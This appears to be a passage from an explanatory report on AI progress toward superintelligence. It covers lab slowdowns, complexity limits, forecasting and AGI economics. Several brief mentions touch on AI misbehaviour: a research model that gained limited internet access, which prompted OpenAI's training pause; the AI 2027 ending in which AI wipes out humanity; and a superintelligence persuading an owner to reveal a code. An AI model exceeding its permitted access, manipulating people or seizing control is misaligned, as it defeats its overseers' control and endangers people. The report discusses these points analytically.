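Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, proposes a more fundamental limit, which he calls the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and price. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because someone with experience of the world must first connect it to physical reality. A model might then recombine human ideas faster than any person without ever going beyond the basic concepts it learned from people.

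The paper illustrates this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. But the example doesn't separate AI from people very well, because no person of that period could have done it alone either, and it took about two centuries of work after Newton. A fairer test would give the model instruments, colleagues and time. Hassabis's Einstein test comes closer, because nearly all the necessary concepts were in place by 1901.

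Games provide some evidence against the barrier. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its network that do not appear in human play and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that involved those concepts. Lerchner could reply that people had supplied the board, the pieces and the rules, so AlphaZero never had to divide up the world for itself. Results from board games therefore cannot settle the disagreement over whether a system can get from raw measurements to useful concepts.

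The proofs of 2026 do not settle it either. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing set of ideas and creating a new one, as quantum theory did. They consider AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, to be mostly exploration. Mathematicians may come to disagree about particular proofs after studying them, because a method that at first looks like a clever combination of existing ideas can turn out to open a new field.

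If the barrier is real, it would limit individual models more than groups. Millions of agents limited to human concepts could still surpass any human organisation through speed and numbers. To go further, AI would have to learn from sensor data and test its ideas in the world. Progress would then depend on how long experiments take, so faster chips would help less.

### Whether the obstacles have a common cause

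Liang Ding and Xintong Wang of the Chinese company Alibaba argue in *Grounded Scaling* (2026) that the data shortage, the abstraction barrier, slow physical experiments and mistrust between agents all stem from AI getting too little reliable information about the real world. They think models have plenty of text but lack independent confirmation that it is true. In their view, the four-route picture is therefore wrong to focus on a race between computing power and a list of obstacles.

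The main example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. It has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. The websites it uses were designed for people, who do not mind if a search gives different results each time or a stock level is out of date. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and at 80% per step this falls to 26%. A more capable model would not help if the supplier's page were wrong.

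Like LeCun's argument about long answers, this calculation leaves out corrections. If the agent could retry each failed step once, the first figure would rise from 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang accept that retries help but point out that they take time and money. Their point about confirmation still holds, since an agent can retry a step only if it learns that the step failed.

Ding and Wang also argue that commercial supply networks are an especially good place to train agents, because it is clear whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Alibaba runs some of the largest such networks, so it would benefit if others agreed. However, Ding and Wang propose experiments that could prove them wrong. If they are right, agents trained in reliable commercial settings should learn from fewer examples than agents trained in simulations or on text the agents themselves wrote.

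The mathematical results of 2026 support half of Ding and Wang's argument. Many of the results depended on reliable checking, but software such as Lean did the checking and no goods were exchanged. Ding and Wang limit their claim to tasks with economic or physical outcomes, or outcomes that several parties have to agree on. Within those limits, their criticism usefully corrects the estimate of tenfold growth, which measures how much computation AI can do but not how much of it anyone can check.

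### Slowing down on purpose

People could also decide to slow AI down. Genewein and colleagues think an accident, military misuse or public anger might lead to taxes, temporary bans or licences for models that use more than a set amount of computing power. But a country or company that slows down alone may fall behind competitors that do not, and those who adopt powerful technologies have tended to gain an advantage, whether or not the technologies improve people's lives. Delay would also postpone any benefits AI could bring to medicine or climate science.

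Two leading laboratories made announcements about this on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

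At tenfold growth a year, effective compute increases by about 30% in six weeks, so a complete halt of that length would be noticeable. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait directly slows the self-improvement loop, but its effect is also small. If a new model normally took six months to contribute to its successor, the wait would lengthen that cycle by about 8%.

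OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted longer than OpenAI had planned. The company has since resumed, without live internet access during frontier training.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that a laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and that the limits would change over time. A shared limit, so far only proposed, would answer the objection about competition if every serious competitor accepted it and others could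 check that they kept to it.

The evaluation problem also applies to it, because the laboratories would need to measure abilities beyond those of people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's average prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and still works above human level. But in 2022, language models already predicted the next token better than people did, even though they were far less capable than people at most jobs, so perplexity does not measure how far a model exceeds human ability in general.

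Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could then keep improving its models while staying within the limit.

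## What superintelligence could not do and why it is hard to forecast

At AGI House, an audience member asked Brin to define superintelligence and suggested that it means having a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. In the *Sergey Brin* transcript, Brin called this "a very unusual point of view" and said most experts would define superintelligence as being smarter than humans. He added that if no fast algorithm for these problems exists, "it doesn't matter if you're a super smart AI, it's still impossible".

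### P, NP and the travelling salesman

Brin's example was the travelling salesman, who has to visit a list of cities and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, the salesman can visit the other 19 in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 and so on down to 1). This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, different tours. A computer that measured a billion tours a second would need almost two years to try them all. With 30 cities, it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

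A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. Sorting a list is in P. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check that quickly. The question "Is there a tour shorter than 5,000 kilometres?" is in NP because you can check a proposed tour by adding up its distances. A fast way to answer that question for any distance would also give you the length of the shortest tour, since you could keep lowering the distance until the answer changed.

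Every problem with a fast algorithm (the class P) also has answers that can be checked quickly (the class NP). The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is also true.

The tour question is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a computer can quickly translate any other NP problem into it. Another example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Tens of thousands of such problems translate into one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

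The questioner's idea was less strange than Brin made it sound. Finding a mathematical proof is a problem of this kind, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly but may have to search an enormous number of candidates to find one. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, including whether P equals NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from that time that whoever proved P equals NP would win all seven million dollars, because they could use the result to find the other six proofs.

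AI can do remarkable things without a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed. Such an algorithm would not be enough for superintelligence either, because it would only find answers that a computer can quickly check, and no computer can quickly check whether a novel is good or a peace treaty will last.

### Why hard problems are often manageable

An algorithm for an NP-complete problem counts as fast only if it is fast on every possible input, including inputs designed to defeat it. In the traveling salesman problem, it must also find the shortest tour. Most people who plan routes don't need the shortest tour or an algorithm that is fast on every possible map.

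Even an algorithm that works on every map can do far better than trying every tour. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published one that finds the best route through each subset of the cities and reuses the results. It takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 420 million, which would take less than a second at a billion steps a second. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and 60 cities would take more than 100,000 years at that speed.

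Modern solvers handle much larger maps by calculating a length that no tour in a given group can beat. If they have already found a tour shorter than that, they discard the group without checking its members. In 2006 researchers used a program called Concorde to find a tour through 85,900 points in a chip-manufacturing problem and prove that it was the shortest. For a map of 1.9 million towns and other places around the world, researchers have a tour that is at most 0.05% longer than the best possible, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company.

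Theorists had long relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of simple conditions holds. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that this is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough.

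Here "eventually" means only for enormous inputs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The proof overturned an assumption behind many theorems, but it did not help anyone solve a practical problem faster.

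P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the October result had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. That conjecture holds that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing a similar formula, the determinant. Theorists had seen it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Aaronson thinks the P versus NP proof might follow soon, though he would not guess when.

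Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", that P and NP differ. He argues in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), posted a week after AGI House published Brin's talk, that such a proof must rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that do not search for a solution. A reader pointed out that a short proof already rules out infinitely many algorithms for another problem. Fortnow's stronger point is that theorists have shown why several standard methods cannot settle the question, but he made it before AI proved VP ≠ VNP.

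Brin had separated the two issues as soon as he heard the question, saying that people might settle P versus NP whether or not anyone can solve NP-complete problems quickly. An AI that proved P and NP differ would have done something extraordinary, but its proof would also show that no later AI, however capable, could have a fast algorithm for every map. Brin also mentioned quantum computers, which could factor large numbers but are not expected by most theorists to solve NP-complete problems quickly.

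### How much smarter than humans

"Smarter than humans" could mean smarter than one person or smarter than all of them together. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts, which is close to the second meaning. They treat millions of cooperating copies of an AI as one system. An AI that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

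Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, under which an AI is superintelligent once working with a large group of people no longer improves its results. This test could be much harder to pass. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for several years afterwards a person working with a chess program could still beat the program alone. They kept the first definition, partly because people with good AI tools might still contribute something long after AI had overtaken them.

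Both definitions compare AI with people. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of Genewein's co-authors, proposed a measure of intelligence that does not mention people at all:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a task and a rule for giving rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones, so Υ(π) measures how well the agent does across all of them.

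Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.128, and an agent with rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 would score 0.104. The first agent scores higher, although it does worse in two of the three environments, including the most complex, because the simplest environment has most of the weight.

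This is a serious weakness for judging which AI would be better at medicine. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unfortunate choice of language can distort the results badly. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuous scale on which human ability is not a special point. They do not try to calculate the score for real systems.

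The top of that scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined. AIXI starts with every program that might be producing the world it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation it drops the programs that predicted something else. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across those that remain. If a light has flashed red ten times, "always red" is a shorter program than "red ten times, then green", so AIXI mostly expects red but still considers green possible. It will press an unfamiliar button if what it learns is likely to bring more reward later.

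No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, though a specialised agent may do better at a particular task. But no computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it considers never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

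AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to deal with this. Programmers have built approximations of AIXI that improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need so much more computing power for each gain that they are useless in practice. AIXI therefore shows that intelligence well above the human level is possible, but not how to build it.

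### What the limits rule out

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The table adds approximate figures for some of them.

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Speed of light | Sending a signal halfway round the Earth in less than 67 milliseconds |
| Landauer's principle | Erasing a bit of information at room temperature with less than 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
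| Bremermann's limit | Processing more than about 10^50 bits a second with a kilogram of matter |
| Bekenstein bound | Storing more than about 3 × 10^42 bits in a kilogram of matter 20 cm across |
| Real time | Finishing an experiment before the process it studies has finished, unless an accurate simulation can replace it |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly, or building everything that someone can describe |
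| Incomplete information | Predicting events that depend on details nobody has measured |
| Complexity theory | Finding the shortest tour quickly on every map, if P and NP differ |
| Logic | Deciding for every program whether it stops, or proving every true statement of arithmetic from one fixed set of axioms |

The physical limits on computing are too remote to matter soon. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and today's chips use many thousands of times more than that for each operation. At that limit, a data centre drawing a gigawatt could erase more than 10^29 bits a second.

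Incomplete information matters much sooner. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, since small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Even a superintelligence with perfect software would be limited by its measurements, and better instruments would extend its forecasts by only a few weeks.

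A limit usually blocks one method of reaching a goal and leaves others open. If someone picks a 12-digit code at random and the lock allows ten attempts, a superintelligence and a child have the same chance of guessing it, one in 100 billion. But the superintelligence might find a flaw in the lock or persuade the owner to reveal the code. Similarly, it could not speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years, though a blood test that reliably predicted the outcome might allow a shorter trial.

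Confident statements about what superintelligence could not do may assume a particular method. Genewein and colleagues write that it could never play provably perfect chess, because that requires an exhaustive search of far too many positions. Checkers shows that a search need not be exhaustive. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and they examined only about one in five million of the game's roughly 5 × 10^20 positions. The same fraction of all chess positions would still be about 10^38, which would take trillions of years to examine at a billion billion positions a second. The prediction is probably right, but it assumes that nobody will find a much better shortcut, and no theorem rules one out. The limit would also make little difference to players, since existing programs already beat every human without playing perfectly.

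To rule out a useful ability, theorists would have to show that good approximations are impossible too. They have done this for a few problems. For example, if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate of the size of the largest group of mutual friends in every network. But this is again a worst-case result, and real social networks may be much easier. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. So nobody can tell from the table whether superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800.

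### Brin's treadmill and Vinge's wall

Brin had discussed forecasting a few weeks before he visited AGI House, in a May 2026 episode of *The Moonshot Podcast* that *Sergey Brin on artificial intelligence* quotes at length. He said that people often see what a new model can do and plan around it, for instance by handing it customer support, but the next year's model can do much more, so the plan is out of date. He thought that if progress froze, people could work out what the world would become "for any specific level of AI". The hard part was imagining what happens if AI keeps improving, which he called "a very complicated treadmill to think through".

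The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued more radically in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the models people use to think about the future would no longer work once technology produced minds greater than ours. He expected such minds within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Science-fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because they could imagine faster spaceships but had trouble imagining what would follow the arrival of characters far more intelligent than themselves.

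According to Brin, people could think through the implications of a superintelligence that had stopped improving, but on Vinge's account even an unchanging superintelligence would make plans that no person could foresee. Brin's claim is more convincing for AI close to human ability, where people can at least ask what they would do with a very large and cheap staff.

Vinge's argument does not rule out every prediction. If you could predict every move of a chess program that plays better than you, you could play as well as it does, so you cannot predict all its moves. You can still predict that it will beat you, because you know its goal and the rules of the game. For a superintelligence, physical and logical limits supply some of the rules, but this kind of prediction also requires knowing its goals, which may be harder. Vinge himself forecast when superintelligence would arrive, but not what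 it would do.

### Errors that compound

Simple arithmetic illustrates Brin's difficulty. A forecaster might expect effective compute to grow tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues do, but the true figure could be 20% lower or higher.

| After | 8 times a year | 10 times a year | 12 times a year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 10 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 512 | 1,000 | 1,728 | 3.4 |
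| 5 years | 33,000 | 100,000 | 249,000 | 7.6 |
| 10 years | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 62 billion | 58 |

An error that hardly matters for next year's plans grows into a 58-fold difference after ten years. The forecaster would also have to judge what the extra computing power lets AI do, which is even more uncertain.

Forecasts of dates are more reliable. Effective compute would reach ten billion times its present level after 11.1 years at the lowest growth rate and after 9.3 years at the highest. So a forecaster could be badly wrong about what AI will be like in 2036 and still be nearly right about when it reaches a particular milestone. This holds only while growth is fairly steady. A self-improvement loop that sped up or faded would change the dates too. Genewein and colleagues recommend using several models at once, tracking a few key measurements, and revising the forecasts often.

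*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast superintelligence despite the difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four colleagues in April 2025. They wrote it as a story, in places month by month, because a detailed scenario forces its writers to answer questions that a general forecast can skip, and lets readers see later where it went wrong. In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year but gave substantial odds to later ones.

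In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on course. In the scenario, for example, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best models actually scored about 75% that summer and passed 80% in November. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its superhuman programmer would arrive about a year late, in March 2028, and superintelligence would follow in the spring of 2029.

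Judging by the evidence from 2026, the scenario may have been about right on how much AI helps researchers but far too optimistic about how much it can do alone. In the scenario, AI made the leading company's algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a speed-up at least that large, although METR measured how fast the models improved overall, not just their algorithms. But Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI could complete.

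Accurate forecasts up to now would be little evidence that the later chapters are right, because those chapters describe a kind of AI that nobody has observed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote two endings, which split when the leading company has to decide whether to slow down. In one, AI wipes out humanity by 2030, and in the other, people keep control of it.

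## Business and human work after AGI

A questioner at AGI House wanted a more modest forecast than the one in *AI 2027* and asked what Google would build next. Brin pointed to the industry's past, when the web and then mobile created huge new markets. Later in the session, someone asked about Google's role over the next twenty years. According to Yara, Brin said the question was too big and moved on to another person's question.

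### What AGI would change about the next wave

The web made publishing cheap, and soon there were more pages than anyone could browse. Brin and Page founded Google to search them, seven years after the web opened to the public. Smartphones later let people carry a map and an internet connection, and Uber's founders saw that people could use a phone that shares its location to summon a car. In both cases, people had to notice the opportunity, raise money, hire staff and win customers.

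AGI could do much of that work, which weakens Brin's joke about the fantastic company. If an AI can work out what comes after AI, anyone who rents the same AI can get the same answer just as quickly, so the idea alone is worth very little. The profits would go to whoever has something competitors cannot get by asking an AI, such as chips, power stations, private data or customers' trust. Google already has plenty of these, so it might do well without a new idea.

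AI may also be followed by several new waves instead of one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if AI keeps accelerating, society will go through a series of upheavals as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another. For example, a new drug industry and a new energy industry might emerge at the same time, both driven by AI.

### When a billion dollars of AI work costs $1,000

Genewein and colleagues also expect that, even without AGI, the mental work today's AI can do will become a commodity like electricity, which buyers can get from many interchangeable suppliers. They call this cognitive industrialization, by analogy with mechanical industrialization.

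Their calculation combines two of the trends behind effective compute, cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms. Together, these trends cut costs by a factor of 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. A task that costs *C* today then costs *C*/4ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the results for a task that costs $1 billion today, at this rate and at a slower and a faster one.

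| Yearly fall in cost | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $15.6 million | $3.9 million | $977,000 |
| Fourfold | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| Tenfold | $1,000 | $10 | 10 cents |

Prices have recently fallen more than fourfold a year. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year according to one study that Genewein and colleagues cite, and 13-fold a year according to another. Part of that fall came from price competition, which cannot lower prices further once suppliers have no profit left.

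If costs fell fourfold each year, a project that costs $5 million today would cost about $5 in ten years. Genewein and colleagues imagine almost anyone paying a few dollars for a run like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

This would be good for customers but difficult for sellers. If the price of a task falls fourfold each year, Google has to sell four times as much after one year, and about a million times as much after ten, to keep its revenue level. It might manage this for a while, since people find new uses for things as they get cheaper. Otherwise, its next big investment would have to be in something built on cheap intelligence, because selling intelligence itself would earn too little. Google has done this before, by giving away search and selling advertisements next to it.

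The arithmetic could fail. It tracks the cost of a fixed task, but the work people want may keep getting harder and need larger models. In cyber-defence, cheaper AI lets attackers make more attempts, so defenders must run more checks and may not spend less. Companies may also use much of the extra computing power for research and simulations instead of serving customers. And if costs stopped falling after five years, the billion-dollar task would still cost $977,000.

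Even then, it would cost about a thousandth of today's price, so the forecast is fairly robust for ordinary tasks that AI can already do. The effect on the economy is much less clear. A drug company could get a thousand candidate drugs for the price of one, but it would still have to test them on patients. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

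### Firms and markets made of agents

Cheap agents would also have to work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economy will change when agents get good at coordination as well as individual skills. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks economists have been wrong to focus on single agents. Companies compete as organisations, so a brilliant agent that cannot work with others may change very little. Imas adds that most benchmarks do not yet measure coordination.

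Good coordination could lift what he calls the Coasian ceiling on the size of firms. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people instead of buying every service on the market because using a market has costs, such as finding suppliers and haggling over contracts. A company grows until organising one more task internally costs more than buying it from outside. Agents that could share information perfectly and never needed a meeting might let a company grow far beyond today's largest.

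But agents would also make markets cheaper to use. Suppose a carmaker needs a part that costs $90 to produce, whoever makes it. Managing the work internally adds $10, while finding and checking a supplier adds $15, so the carmaker produces the part itself. If agents cut the first cost to $2 and the second to $1, it should buy the part instead. Agents could therefore lead to a few giant companies or many tiny ones, depending on which cost falls further.

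The audience member's "agent-native society" might need markets with new rules. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered some in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expected trading among agents to develop without planning and in close connection with the human economy, so that a crash among agents could spread to people's savings. Developers could instead design the agents' market deliberately and limit what passes between it and the human economy. One proposal is to auction scarce resources and give every user's agent the same budget, so that rich users cannot outbid everyone else. But rich users could still pay for a more capable agent, which might get more out of the same budget.

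Such markets would need infrastructure to identify agents, record their agreements and settle disputes, which is close to what the questioner suggested as Google's next bet. Agents might need this infrastructure less if most were copies of one model. Genewein and colleagues describe both a market of diverse specialists and a huge collective of near-identical agents that share everything they learn, but do not say which is more likely. Bratton and colleagues emphasise that people would have to learn to govern such a network and live within it.

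### Why the economy has hardly changed so far

In November 2026 Imas wrote that agents' abilities had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, had predicted that change would be slow. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can speed up invention, but adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

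Electricity is their model for this. Electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about forty years after Edison's first power stations. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, count electricity as normal too. Genewein and colleagues therefore understate this view when they write that it limits AI's effects to the scale of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect an upheaval mainly about how fast change will happen and whether people will stay in control.

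Brin gave some support to this view at AGI House, when someone from heavy industry asked how firms with old processes could use frontier AI. According to Yara, he said that large companies were experimenting with AI to design cars and aircraft, usually in side projects that did not involve their main teams. He was not sure the experiments had fully succeeded. Companies often automated tedious office work, but using AI for the mechanical engineering of their core products was still experimental.

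Adoption inside Google has been much faster. Its safety report showed that AI was doing much more of the company's coding in September than in April, although people still had to guide most changes. But Google builds the AI, employs people who know how to use it, and can test code automatically. A hospital has none of these advantages, so Google's figures are better evidence of how fast adoption can happen than of how fast it will happen elsewhere.

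Imas's observation is consistent with both views. He thinks the economy may look unchanged until agents coordinate well enough, and then change a great deal. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the change will be gradual throughout. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets, so a lasting break in wages would be an early sign that he is right.

The comparison with electricity is also weak because an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas AGI could rewrite a company's old software, plan the new workflow and train the staff. This would shorten delays caused by a lack of skill or effort, but it would do less about those caused by safety rules, construction or a manager's reasonable refusal to hand over a decision. Forty years therefore seems too long an estimate for office work, though it may not be for hospitals.

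### Who would receive the income

If AGI did take over most work, many people would lose their wages while the owners of machines grew richer. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for dealing with this by how much each would protect people's welfare, how much democratic power it would give them, how feasible it is, and whether it would hold up in different scenarios. The institute's essays are not Google's official view, as Constantin reports, though Google has an obvious interest in the subject.

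A research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies, for situations that range from a mild disturbance to a world without human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. Under this tax, the government pays people who earn little. If the guarantee is *G*, earnings are *y* and the payment shrinks by a fraction *t* of each dollar earned, the payment is

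*G* − *ty*

With a guarantee of $20,000 and *t* at 0.5, someone with no earnings receives $20,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $15,000 and has $25,000 in total, so working still raises their income. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $40,000. If AI halved the pay of someone earning $40,000, they would automatically receive $10,000.

This example shows why the paper calls its strategy "least regret". The payments stay small if AI destroys few jobs and grow if it destroys many. But they would grow just as wage tax revenue fell, so in the extreme case the government would have to tax capital instead. The ranking came from an automated multi-agent evaluation, which can compare many policies quickly but is weak evidence of how people would respond to them.

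Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly matches its proposals to the size of the shock. It prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance in a milder scenario, and considers basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared ownership if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic says it is less certain about the second case.

Cash payments do not determine who owns the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Trammell and Ho assume that AGI includes full robotics, and they leave aside how the state would raise the money.

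| Proposal | What people would get | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Only through voting for those who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
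| Basic capital with kill switches | Their own machines, with a device to shut them down | They can stop production directly |

The last proposal sounds absurd, and Trammell and Ho say it would be very risky if done badly. They include it as an extreme example of direct control over capital. Owners could switch off their machines, much as striking workers withhold their labour. Workers gained political power after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed their labour and workers could withhold it. If robots do all the work, people who live on a basic income have nothing to withhold, and a future government might stop paying it.

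Trammell and Ho point out, however, that rich countries already support many people whose labour employers do not value highly, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the elderly used to work and most voters expect to grow old. These facts give other people reasons to protect pensions, but those reasons might not extend to supporting a permanently jobless majority.

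Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital even though people could buy shares with a cash income. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership would protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. A large fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

The questioner who raised Google's next twenty years also asked what only people would be able to do after superintelligence, and Brin said more about this than about Google. He replied that the line between human and machine abilities kept moving. People had once treated chess as a mark of intelligence, yet they kept playing it after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He added that Go players had improved since AlphaGo, and named Lee Sedol and Ke Jie.

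Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI appeared, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The study covered more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Using 58 billion simulated game patterns, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move the program preferred. The smaller the difference, the better the player's move. After superhuman AI appeared, players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

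Another study, by Choi and colleagues, covered the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional games. According to *Computers and chess masters*, move quality was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Each player makes about 15 of those moves per game, so even small gains per move add up.

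Players might have improved for other reasons, so the timing alone cannot show that AI caused this. The same paper describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but together with the sudden rise in 2017, the comparison makes a strong case that AI was the cause.

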